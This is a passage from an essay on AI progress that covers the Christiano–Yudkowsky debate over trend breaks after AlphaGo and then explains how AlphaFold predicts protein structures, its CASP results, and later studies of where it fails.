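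Trying to remove every advantage leads to odd results. Tournament rules forbid a human player to try out moves on a spare board, yet AlphaGo's search does roughly that. Canaan and colleagues point out that if the organisers gave the human a spare board, then notes, then a computer, the human might end up relaying the moves of the same program they were playing against. They conclude that only a system practically equivalent to a flesh-and-blood person could compete with complete fairness, and that success at any single game cannot show human-level intelligence.

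The quality of Lee's and AlphaGo's inferences can be compared even if their match was not completely fair. Both had the same evidence, the position on the board, and AlphaGo usually chose better. Its practice and computing power help explain why. Pressure is more of a problem for the comparison, since it could have made Lee play below his real strength, but it is a poor explanation for AlphaGo Master's 60 straight online wins.

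### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky returned to AlphaGo in an argument with Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, with slightly weaker systems appearing before any extremely powerful one. Yudkowsky replied that a small change in technology can cause a large change in results. He said AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go.

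A week later Christiano and Yudkowsky went through the figures with Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting AI progress. Christiano measured progress in stones, the handicap needed to make a game even. By his account, programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 or 5 stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, four years earlier by his count, and about one of those stones came from extra computing power. That put it roughly on schedule. The 2017 version was about 8 stones stronger again, which Christiano first put at five or six years ahead of schedule.

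Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight to make the line look smooth, and asked for Elo ratings. Christiano said that the graph dated from 2014, but redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the 2017 program was about 3,200 points above the 2012 ones, which meant 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano lowered this to about ten years to account for better hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, and agreed that ten was "a lot bigger than 5".

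Even the first AlphaGo fits the trend less well than Christiano's figures imply. Progress had slowed before it, as Crazy Stone and Zen had reached only 6 dan by 2015, one or two ranks above the best programs of 2012. AlphaGo on a single machine was then 961 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone, or about 4 stones by DeepMind's conversion of 230 points per stone. It brought Go programs back to the long-term trend, but in a single jump.

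People who extrapolated the trend beforehand got different answers. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita predicted superhuman play in about four years, which was one year too early. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs improving by a rank a year might beat the world champion in about a decade. Forecasters adjusted quickly after the win over Fan Hui became public. Just before the match with Lee, the prediction sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 64% and 65% chance of winning, respectively. Yudkowsky remembered a figure of 20%, and said he had meant only the forecasters with the best records.

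Christiano's main defence was that few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind did. He argued that large jumps happen in neglected fields and become rarer as a technology attracts money and competitors, which he expected to happen with any AI that could transform the economy. He agreed that if AI research by AI systems progressed as AlphaZero had, it would be extremely fast. The dispute was therefore about whether the last steps to general AI would take place in a crowded field or a neglected one, which results from a board game could not settle.

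That November Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over EfficientZero, a newer system based on MuZero that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. The data-saving version of MuZero had reached higher scores but used about 39 days of play per game. In Chollet's terms this was a large gain in learning efficiency, and Yudkowsky thought it contradicted Christiano's view of steady progress. Christiano guessed that efficiency on this test had improved about fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years, so he thought the new result was not far out of line. He also argued that if he gives an event a 10% chance, its happening counts against him only if the rival view gave it a higher chance, and that the rival view must then lose credit when nothing unusual happens.

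Suppose Christiano gives each of ten projects a 10% chance of a sudden jump, and a hypothetical rival gives each a 20% chance. Each jump doubles the odds in the rival's favour, and each ordinary result multiplies them by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. One jump and nine ordinary results together multiply the odds by 2 × 0.89⁹ ≈ 0.7, which slightly favours Christiano. Two jumps and eight ordinary results multiply them by about 1.6, which favours the rival. Citing only AlphaGo leaves out the results of the other nine projects.

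Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually gave probabilities that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* covers any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports. Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky's view at least a two-thirds chance of being the better guide to such events. Epoch AI found that the medals showed little about progress in AI's abilities, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve.

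## 2018 to 2021: AlphaFold predicts protein structures

Go and chess have exact rules, and a program can generate as many practice games as its developers can pay for. Biology has neither advantage, so the results in those games left open whether learned methods could beat expert ones on a scientific problem. DeepMind took up the problem of predicting protein shapes and entered versions of AlphaFold in the CASP contests of 2018 and 2020. AlphaFold had to learn from a limited number of laboratory results, and its competitors had been improving their methods for more than twenty years.

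### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue, and the order of the residues is the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen used chemicals to unfold an enzyme, ribonuclease. When he removed the chemicals, the chain folded up again and the enzyme worked as before. The chain's amino acid sequence must therefore largely determine its shape, so in principle a program could calculate the shape from the sequence.

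In the late 1960s, Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein has too many possible shapes to try them all. If each residue could take only three positions, a chain of 100 residues would have 3^100 ≈ 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, and a program that tested ten trillion a second would need more than 10^27 years. Real proteins often fold in milliseconds, so Levinthal concluded that each protein must follow a specific pathway to its final shape. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, call this argument fallacious, because the energy of the chain falls steadily as it folds, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl without visiting every point on the way. There are still too many shapes for a program to test one by one.

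Laboratories determine the shapes of proteins mainly by scattering X-rays off protein crystals, and one structure can take months or years of work. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that about 100,000 proteins have known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. Most of these structures are in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB).

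### Earlier methods

The most direct approach is to simulate the physics by calculating the forces between the atoms and moving them in tiny steps. According to Jumper and colleagues, this has proved very hard even for medium-sized proteins because the simulations need too much computation, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and nobody has a sufficiently accurate model of the forces.

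Copying the structure of a related protein works much better, but only when such a structure is known. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* describes how proteins with a common ancestor keep substantially the same fold even after their sequences no longer look related. A modeller finds a relative in the PDB, lays the new sequence over its structure and adjusts the details.

Fragment assembly needs only short stretches of a protein to resemble parts of known proteins. Its best-known program is Rosetta, from the laboratory of the biochemist David Baker. Rosetta looks up the shapes that similar stretches of a few residues take in known proteins, and swaps these fragments in and out at random. An expert-designed scoring function, based partly on physics and partly on statistics, rates each result. The method could predict the structures of some small proteins, but larger ones have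 too many combinations of fragments to search.

The idea that led to AlphaFold uses related sequences with unknown structures. Two residues far apart in the chain can touch in the folded protein. If one is lysine, which carries a positive charge, and the other is glutamate, which carries a negative charge, they attract each other. A mutation that turns the lysine into glutamate puts two negative charges side by side and may damage the protein, but a second mutation that turns the original glutamate into lysine can repair the damage. The two positions therefore tend to change together over millions of years. The following invented alignment shows eight related proteins at three positions, with K for lysine and E for glutamate.

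| Relative | Position 12 | Position 47 | Position 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | E | K |
| 2 | K | E | E |
| 3 | K | E | K |
| 4 | K | E | E |
| 5 | E | K | K |
| 6 | E | K | E |
| 7 | E | K | K |
| 8 | E | K | E |

Positions 12 and 47 always have opposite charges, while position 80 varies independently of both. A standard measure of such links is the mutual information,

M = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

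where p(a) and p(b) are the shares of sequences with amino acid a at one position and b at the other, and p(a,b) is the share with both. For positions 12 and 47, the pairs K–E and E–K each have a share of 0.5, so M = 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1. For positions 12 and 80, all four pairs have a share of 0.25, so M = 0. The table suggests that residues 12 and 47 touch.

Eight sequences are far too few to prove that two residues touch. If relatives 1 to 4 descend from one ancestor and 5 to 8 from another, a single pair of mutations long ago would produce the same table. Residues can also be linked indirectly. If residue 12 touches 47 and 47 touches 90, then 12 and 90 may change together without touching. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that researchers first proposed the method in 1994, but from 2000 to 2014 only about 20% of the most confident predictions of contacts between distant parts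 of the chain were correct. Better statistical methods raised this to just under 50% in 2016.

### CASP and AlphaFold's first entry

CASP's organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve. Expert teams typically have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. The hardest category, free modelling, consists of proteins with no detectable relative of known structure. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, even the easier targets are harder on average than a random recent addition to the PDB.

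To calculate the GDT score, the assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and look at one carbon atom in each residue, the alpha carbon, which marks the path of the chain. They find the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and average the four:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

If the percentages are 40, 70, 90 and 100, the score is 75. A score around 20 is little better than random, and a score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right.

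In 1996 the best models of easy target proteins scored above 80, while those of hard targets scored below 20. Twenty years later, the best models of the hardest targets reached only about 40.

The first AlphaFold entered the CASP competition in 2018. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* reports that its neural network had 21 million weights and learned from roughly 29,000 proteins. The network used the alignment statistics to predict how far apart each pair of residues was likely to be, which is more informative than predicting only whether they were in contact. A second, hand-written stage turned the predictions into a score and adjusted the angles of the chain until the score stopped improving. *Deep Learning in Proteomics* adds that this stage used terms from Rosetta to stop atoms from overlapping.

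AlphaFold came first, with a median GDT of 58.9 on free-modelling targets against 52.5 for the next group. Its lead was modest because rival groups were also using neural networks, and DeepMind had built on ideas from other CASP participants. By 2020, several groups had overtaken the 2018 version, but DeepMind had replaced it with a completely different program.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for sequences related to the target protein. One database, BFD, covers 2.2 billion protein sequences in about 66 million families. Standard tools line up the matches in a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each protein and a column for each position. If the search finds related proteins whose structures are known, the program can also use a few of those structures.

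The neural network turns this input into two tables. One starts as the alignment. The other, the pair representation, has a row and a column for every residue, so the table has 10,000 cells for a protein of 100 residues. The cell for residues 12 and 47 collects evidence about how those two residues lie relative to each other. Every cell in both tables contains a list of numbers, and training determines what the numbers stand for.

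The Evoformer, the largest part of the network, updates the two tables 48 times in a row. Within the alignment it uses attention, in which each cell takes in a weighted average of other cells, with weights calculated from their contents. If the pair representation suggests that residues 12 and 47 are close, the cells for position 12 give more weight to those for position 47.

Information also flows from the alignment to the pair representation. If we code lysine in the table above as (1, 0) and glutamate as (0, 1), we can multiply each number at position 12 by each number at position 47 for each relative, then add up the results over all eight relatives. The sums are 0 for K–K, 4 for K–E, 4 for E–K and 0 for E–E, which shows that the two positions change together. For positions 12 and 80, all four sums are 2. AlphaFold does the same calculation with learned codes. It repeats the calculation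 in every block of the Evoformer, so the network can use the alignment again after refining its estimate of the structure.

The triangle updates then make the pair representation more consistent. Three residues i, j and k form a triangle, so their distances must satisfy

d(i,j) ≤ d(i,k) + d(k,j).

If residues 12 and 47 are 6 ångströms apart, and 47 and 90 are 7 apart, then 12 and 90 can't be more than 13 apart. A table whose cell for 12 and 90 implied 30 ångströms could not describe a real object. AlphaFold's network updates the cell for residues i and j by combining the cells for i and k with those for j and k, over every possible k. The network is not forced to obey the inequality. Training determines how much two pairs in a triangle affect the third.

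The structure module turns the tables into a 3D structure. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid triangle of three atoms that can move and turn freely. All the triangles start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module moves them into place over several rounds. Neighbouring residues don't have to stay connected during these rounds, so the module can correct every part of the protein at once. In a connected chain, turning one joint would move everything beyond it. In each round, residues exchange information about points in space in a way that doesn't depend on the protein's overall orientation. Small additional networks predict the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another.

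Training compares the result with the experimental structure. The main error measure lines up the two structures on one residue's triangle, finds how far each atom is from its true position, and repeats this for every residue:

error = average over k and i of min(c, ‖T_k⁻¹x_i − T*_k⁻¹x*_i‖).

Here x_i is the predicted position of atom i, T_k is the position and orientation of residue k's triangle, and the asterisks mark the true values. The limit c stops a few distant atoms from dominating. If the network predicts both halves of a protein correctly but gets the hinge between them wrong, a single alignment would make most atoms look misplaced, whereas this measure counts each half as right when the structures are aligned on a residue in that half. It also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which comparing distances between atoms cannot do.

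One of the network's other training tasks is to restore letters that the training program has hidden or changed in the alignment. To do this well, it has to learn which positions change together, without being given a formula for these links.

Recycling feeds the finished tables and structure back into the network as extra input, three more times. To see how the predicted structure changes along the way, Jumper and colleagues trained separate structure modules to produce a shape after each of the 48 Evoformer blocks in all four passes. For a bacterial transport protein called LmrP, the network found the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein with few known relatives from the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged parts of the shape many times and needed almost the full depth of the network.

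The team first trained the network on PDB structures released up to April 2018. It then ran the network on about 356,000 sequences with no known structure and kept the parts of the predictions that had high confidence. A new network learned from a mixture of 75% of these predictions and 25% real structures. The new network could improve on the first, rather than repeat its mistakes, because it had to reach the same answers from less evidence. The first network had worked from full alignments, while the new one saw cropped proteins and thinned-out alignments. Jumper and colleagues report that this training improved accuracy considerably. AlphaZero's training was similar in that a network had to reproduce in one step what a search had found in hundreds of steps.

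AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy. For each residue, a measure called lDDT checks how well the prediction preserves the distances to nearby residues, and the network learns to predict this score as a number from 0 to 100, the pLDDT. On 10,795 protein chains released after the training data, the average relation was

actual score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17.

Chains with a pLDDT of 90 had an actual score of about 89 on average. The estimates were less exact for individual chains, with a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual scores.

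### What each part contributes

Jumper and colleagues retrained the system with parts removed and compared the results on the CASP14 proteins and on 2,261 newer PDB chains with little resemblance to known structures. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who reviewed their work before publication, says he was shocked that replacing the structure module's spatial attention with a much simpler calculation made almost no difference. The table combines his reading with effects that Jumper and colleagues describe, some of them from separate tests.

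| Change to the system | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| No spatial attention in the structure module | Almost none |
| No spatial attention and no recycling | A considerable loss |
| Only one of two kinds of triangle update | Still high, but lower than with both |
| No training on its own predictions | Still high, but considerably lower |
| No hidden-letter task | A substantial loss for proteins with few relatives |
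| No BFD database | −0.4 GDT |
| No MGnify, a database of DNA from environmental samples | −0.7 GDT |
| Neither database | −6.1 GDT |
| No final physics-based clean-up | None |

The parts overlap in function, so removing one at a time understates what each contributes. Either database can largely replace the other, and recycling can make up for much of what is lost without the spatial attention. It is unclear how much recycling itself contributes. Jumper and colleagues write that it helped markedly, while AlQuraishi thought that removing it alone changed little, and a reader of his post disagreed with him.

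Without the databases, scores fell by 6.1 points on average. Most proteins barely changed, but a few lost more than 20 points. On the larger PDB set, accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and adding sequences beyond about 100 helped little. Jumper and colleagues suppose that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but can then refine it without relying much on the alignment.

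### The CASP14 results

CASP14 ran from May to July 2020, with 97 groups from 19 countries. AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT of 92.4 over 92 domains (parts of proteins that fold as units). It scored above 90 on 58 of them and above 70 on 87, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*. Other groups outscored it on only four targets.

| Measure at CASP14 | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
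|---|---|---|
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Sum of z-scores | 244.0 | 90.8 |

The z-score measures how many standard deviations a group's prediction is above the average for that target. To calculate the backbone error, the researchers lay the predicted structure over the experimental one, keep the 95% of alpha carbons that fit best, and take the square root of the mean squared distance between the matching atoms. Leaving out the worst 5% lowers every group's error, but it cannot explain the threefold difference between AlphaFold and its nearest rival. Their 95% confidence intervals, 0.85 to 1.16 ångströms for AlphaFold and 2.7 to 4.0 for the rival, do not overlap. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold typically placed the backbone to within the width of an atom.

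CASP was a fairer comparison in most respects than the chess matches that DeepMind organised itself. Outsiders chose the targets and scored the results, and the structures were not yet public, so nobody could have trained on them. Every group received the same sequences and could search public databases. DeepMind's collaborators had built one database, BFD, but they released it and several other teams used it. AlphaFold scored only 0.4 points lower without it.

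DeepMind entered the category for expert teams, which allows manual changes, and its staff made changes that mattered on three targets. One was an RNA polymerase, an enzyme of 2,180 residues. The network had trained on pieces of 256 residues, and it predicted some parts of the full chain as almost unfolded. This is the kind of failure that Marcus predicts outside the range of the training examples. The team first worked around it by predicting sections separately and giving them back to the network as templates. Then they trained the network further on pieces of 384 residues, after which it handled the whole chain without help. In the worst-affected domain, the GDT was 31 in the original full-chain prediction, 72 in the submitted one and 69 with the improved automatic system. The team still expected much longer proteins to cause the same problem.

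Together, the interventions raised the average GDT by 1.14 points over the automatic system in use when each target came out, and by 0.01 points over the improved system at the end of the contest. The learned system was therefore responsible for nearly all of AlphaFold's lead.

The paper contains an error that overstates how well AlphaFold ranked its own predictions. DeepMind submitted five predictions for each target and ranked them by pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score. The five averaged 87.32, the top-ranked ones 88.01 and the best of each five 88.81. Jumper and colleagues conclude that the ranking achieved 86% of the possible gain, but these figures give 0.69 out of 1.49, or 46%. pLDDT was useful for choosing between similar predictions, though less so than they claim.

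### Expert groups, their programs and experiment

No person can work out a protein's structure by reading a sequence of 300 letters, so AlphaFold competed against research groups and their software rather than a human champion. The groups' own judgement was already becoming less of an advantage by 2007, when Moult, Fidelis and colleagues noted in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that automatic servers were closing in on human modelling teams.

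More than half of the CASP14 entries used some form of deep learning, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). Baker's group came second with trRosetta, which uses some of DeepMind's 2018 ideas. The contest was therefore mostly between a system learned end to end and programs that combined learned predictions with hand-written stages. The best evidence for comparing AlphaFold with the older expert methods is the rise in scores on the hardest targets, from about 40 in 2016 to about 85 in 2020. The targets were different and the databases had grown, but the databases also grew enormously between 2000 and 2014, and contact prediction did not improve in that period.

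The CASP contest added a category for refining models in 2008, on the assumption that data-based methods would reach a limit and only physics, or something close to it, could provide atomic accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that this assumption appears to have been wrong. In 2020, only four refinement methods improved their starting models on average, and no refined model approached the accuracy AlphaFold reached directly.

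AlphaFold's predictions can also be compared with experimental structures. Measurements contain errors, so even a perfect prediction would rarely score 100, and the organisers consider a score of about 90 competitive with an experimental structure. AlphaFold exceeded that score for about two-thirds of the targets. Some of the remaining disagreement came from the experiments. In seven cases that one assessor examined, the best models differed from the crystal structure at 105 residues. Of these, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their natural position.

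AlphaFold scored very poorly on one target, T1029, whose structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance. Researchers then re-examined the laboratory's measurements and found that AlphaFold's model fitted them better than the laboratory's own structure did. Their corrected structure agreed with the prediction at a GDT of 89. AlphaFold had learned from structures that experimenters worked out, yet its prediction for T1029 was more accurate than the experimenters' original structure. This is further evidence against the human-ceiling claim, although it comes from a single protein.

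The predictions also helped researchers solve structures experimentally. To interpret X-ray data, crystallographers often need a first guess at the protein's shape, and a wrong guess usually fails. Andrei Lupas, a CASP14 assessor, told Chemistry World that his department had been unable to solve one protein's structure for a decade, then solved it in half an hour with AlphaFold's model. CASP14 models helped to solve three difficult crystal structures in this way.

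About a third of the targets scored below 90, and GDT measures only the backbone. AlphaFold's worst failure not explained by experimental error was on a protein from the flagellum, a bacterium's tail, where dozens of copies fit into one another. AlphaFold scored 50 on it, partly because the groups had to predict a single copy on its own. CASP14 had few targets, but Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on thousands of newer PDB chains. Over 3,144 chains without a close relative in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. That is a little worse than at CASP14, but these were whole chains, which are harder to predict correctly than single domains.

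Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, and David Baker received the other half for computational protein design (Science News, *Work on protein structure and design wins the 2024 chemistry Nobel*, 2024).

### Expert knowledge in AlphaFold's design

AlphaFold contains much more expert knowledge than AlphaGo Zero, which started with little beyond the rules of Go. Its designers built in:

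- the discovery that related proteins share a shape and that linked changes reveal contacts, which is the reason for using alignments at all;
- the geometry of triangles, which determines how the pair representation exchanges information;
- the rigid shape of the backbone unit, and the fact that turning a protein does not change its structure;
- a penalty for impossible bonds and overlapping atoms, applied late in training, and a final clean-up with a standard formula for the forces between atoms.

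AlphaFold leaves out most of what earlier programs used to choose between shapes. It has no library of fragments, no fixed statistic for linked changes and no formula for hydrogen bonds, the weak bonds that hold much of a protein together. It learned from examples to place these bonds correctly.

AlQuraishi illustrates the difference with the triangle inequality, which many groups, including his own, had tried to build into their networks as a mathematical rule. DeepMind only designed its network so that the three sides of a triangle could influence one another, and left the rest to training. Expert knowledge therefore made some things easier for the network to learn, but its conclusions came from the data.

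AlphaFold's training data also came from experts. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that the system was built on decades of experimental structure determination. But these structures are evidence, and the competing groups had access to the same archive. Learning from them did not make AlphaFold hand-designed, just as learning from game records did not make AlphaGo hand-designed.

The hand-design claim had some support in this field until 2020. Jumper and colleagues mention several earlier networks that predicted atom positions directly, none of which had matched the hand-crafted programs. AlphaFold removed that support, so the claim fails for the central judgement, which is what shape a sequence will take. Baker's group reported similar accuracy with its own deep-learning system in 2021, so the result probably did not depend on something only DeepMind had.

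Jumper and colleagues credit AlphaFold's built-in geometry with letting the network learn "far more efficiently from the limited data in the PDB". This is plausible, because new structures are slow to obtain. Nobody has shown that a general-purpose network could have done as well from the same structures. AlphaFold therefore does not support the view that expert knowledge is a hindrance, and it fits Marcus's argument that deep learning benefits from the right built-in structure better than AlphaGo Zero does.

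Some of the built-in knowledge was unnecessary. The final clean-up fixed unrealistic bonds without making the predictions more accurate, and the spatial attention was almost redundant as long as recycling remained. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced the structure module with a more general technique but kept the pair representation and the triangle updates.

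## 2021 to 2026: Where AlphaFold and its successors hold and fail

AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the CASP14 proteins very accurately, but many new proteins resemble ones in its training data. It may have learned general rules about which shapes suit which sequences, or it may have stored many shapes and learned to match new sequences to them. The second explanation fits the pattern-only claim better. To distinguish between the two, researchers have tested AlphaFold and its successors on unfamiliar folds, proteins with two shapes and proteins with deliberately altered sequences.

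Crystallographers provided some early evidence that AlphaFold had learned general rules when they used its predictions as first guesses at a protein's shape. *AlphaFold two years on* cites cases in which AlphaFold's prediction worked after every guess taken from the PDB had failed, including one protein with a fold nobody had seen before. AlphaFold cannot have memorized that whole fold, though it may have assembled it from pieces in its training data.

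### A learned energy function

A protein chain tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, so Rosetta's designers gave it an energy formula to minimise. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, suggested that AlphaFold 2 had learned its own energy formula. They hypothesised that the network uses the alignment of related sequences to find roughly the right region of possible shapes, then moves to the nearest energy minimum.

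To test this, they took the alignment away. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence together with a decoy, a candidate structure that might be right or wrong, in the input slot meant for structures of related proteins. They replaced the decoy's own amino acids with blanks and removed most of its side-chain atoms, so that AlphaFold could not simply match one sequence to another. Then they rated each decoy by

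score = pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output).

The TM-score measures how similar two overall shapes are, from 0 to 1, and pTM is AlphaFold's estimate of that score for its own prediction. The third factor is needed because AlphaFold may discard a bad decoy and build a better structure, which would produce high confidence for a decoy that should score low.

The first test used 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The rank correlation between the score and the decoys' real quality averaged 0.925, where 1 is a perfect ordering. It averaged 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a neural network built for this task, and 0.760 for Rosetta's energy formula. AlphaFold could recognise good structures, but it generally could not find them without an alignment or a decoy. Its predictions for these proteins then had an average TM-score of only 0.408.

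Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on CASP14 proteins, whose structures appeared after AlphaFold's training data. AlphaFold ranked other groups' predictions better than any method entered in CASP14's ranking category. It could not have recalled these structures, so it must have learned something about how well a sequence fits a shape. They also linked two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose structures and the other to judge them, much as AlphaGo's search proposes positions for its value network to judge. This improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, compared with running AlphaFold on the sequence alone.

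The paper uses "energy" to mean a function whose best value lies near the true structure. This function need not equal the physical free energy, so it can separate good structures from bad ones and still be wrong about which of two plausible shapes a protein prefers.

### Predictions against experimental data

Most tests compare a prediction with the model deposited in the PDB, which is partly an interpretation. X-ray experiments produce a map of where the electrons are, and a crystallographer fits the atoms into it. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with the maps themselves. They calculated maps for 102 crystal structures without using the deposited models, but they started from AlphaFold predictions, so any remaining bias should favour AlphaFold.

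The deposited models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Part of the gap came from gradual bending across the whole molecule. After Terwilliger and colleagues warped the predictions to remove the bending, the average correlation rose to 0.67.

Some disagreement is normal, because a protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. So the researchers also compared pairs of PDB structures of the same molecule in two crystal forms. The table gives the errors in the positions of the alpha carbons.

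| Comparison | Median error | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Prediction, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same molecule, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold's confidence is clearly informative, since errors grow as it falls. But 86% of the residues in this sample had a pLDDT above 90, so by these figures about two-thirds of the large errors were among them. The sample was also unusually easy, since only 36% of residues in AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins score above 90.

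Side chains matter most in drug design, and AlphaFold's predictions of them were also less reliable than a second crystal structure of the same protein. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains pointed in a different direction from the deposited model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the experimental data. Between two crystal forms of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. The share of incompatible side chains was also 7% among the residues that the laboratories singled out for discussion in their own publications.

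For the CASP14 target T1029, AlphaFold's model fitted the measurements better than the laboratory's structure did. Terwilliger and colleagues found that where the two differ in crystallography, the deposited model normally agrees much better with the data. This does not make AlphaFold's inferences poor, because an inference should be judged against the evidence available. The crystallographers had X-ray measurements of the protein, whereas AlphaFold had its sequence and those of its relatives, and no earlier method did nearly as well from sequences. Experiment is still better for someone who needs the structure itself, and Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

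### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two different folds. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH is a pair of helices until the protein binds to DNA and the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. That end then refolds into a barrel of flat strands. If AlphaFold has learned the energies of proteins, it should predict both folds.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024), Lauren Porter's group at the US National Institutes of Health tested this on 92 fold-switching proteins, counting a success when a method produced both known folds. Two of the methods change the alignment to encourage varied predictions. SPEACH_AF hides some of the alignment's columns, and AF-cluster runs AlphaFold on small groups of similar sequences.

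| Method | Both folds found, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF | 7 |
| AF-cluster | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

Reaching the combined total of 35% took more than 280,000 predicted structures, and the training data probably included both folds of most of these proteins. The group then made about 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins whose second fold became known only after training, and found the second fold of one.

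Ranking structures by AlphaFold 2's confidence scores made the results worse. About 30% of AF-cluster's structures matched neither fold, but the share was nearly 70% among its highest-ranked structures. Where experiments had established which fold has the lower energy, AlphaFold 2 favoured that fold only half the time, no better than chance.

Missing evidence for the second fold in the alignment could explain some of these failures without memorisation. For 56 of the proteins, however, an earlier analysis had found linked changes in the related sequences that pointed to both folds, and AlphaFold 2 missed the second fold in 35 of them. Many proteins switch folds only when they bind a partner, but supplying the partner led to just two successes that single-chain predictions had missed.

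Training the same network without the second folds can test whether AlphaFold 2 memorised them. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) tested CFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2's network that other researchers had trained on a smaller set of structures, on eight fold-switching proteins. CFold's training set contained the main fold of all eight but the second fold of only one, an engineered protein. Given full alignments, CFold predicted all nine of these proteins' folds that were in its training set and none of the seven that were not. Given only selected branches of a protein's family tree, it predicted one of the seven, along with some wrong structures that it rated more highly than the right ones. AlphaFold 2 itself predicts both folds of seven of the eight proteins.

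AlphaFold 2 may have done better because its larger training set taught it broader principles. Schafer and Porter think this unlikely, because CFold was trained on more than 50,000 structures and the same network does nearly as well with 10,000 as with 100,000. They concede that the best test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 without these second folds, which would take a great deal of computing. The sample of eight proteins is also very small. CFold's developers had found that it could predict unseen shapes that were fairly close to the main one, so it does generalise to similar shapes.

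AlphaFold can also go wrong on proteins with a single fold when its training data contain a related protein with a different fold. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* gives the example of BCCIP, a human protein linked to cancer. Cells make it in two versions, alpha and beta, which have related sequences but completely different folds.

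These results are compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's. Most of their decoys were worse than the true structure, and AlphaFold could distinguish them from it. The two folds of a switching protein are both good structures, and choosing between them requires a more exact estimate of energy than AlphaFold seems to make.

### AlphaFold 3 and binding

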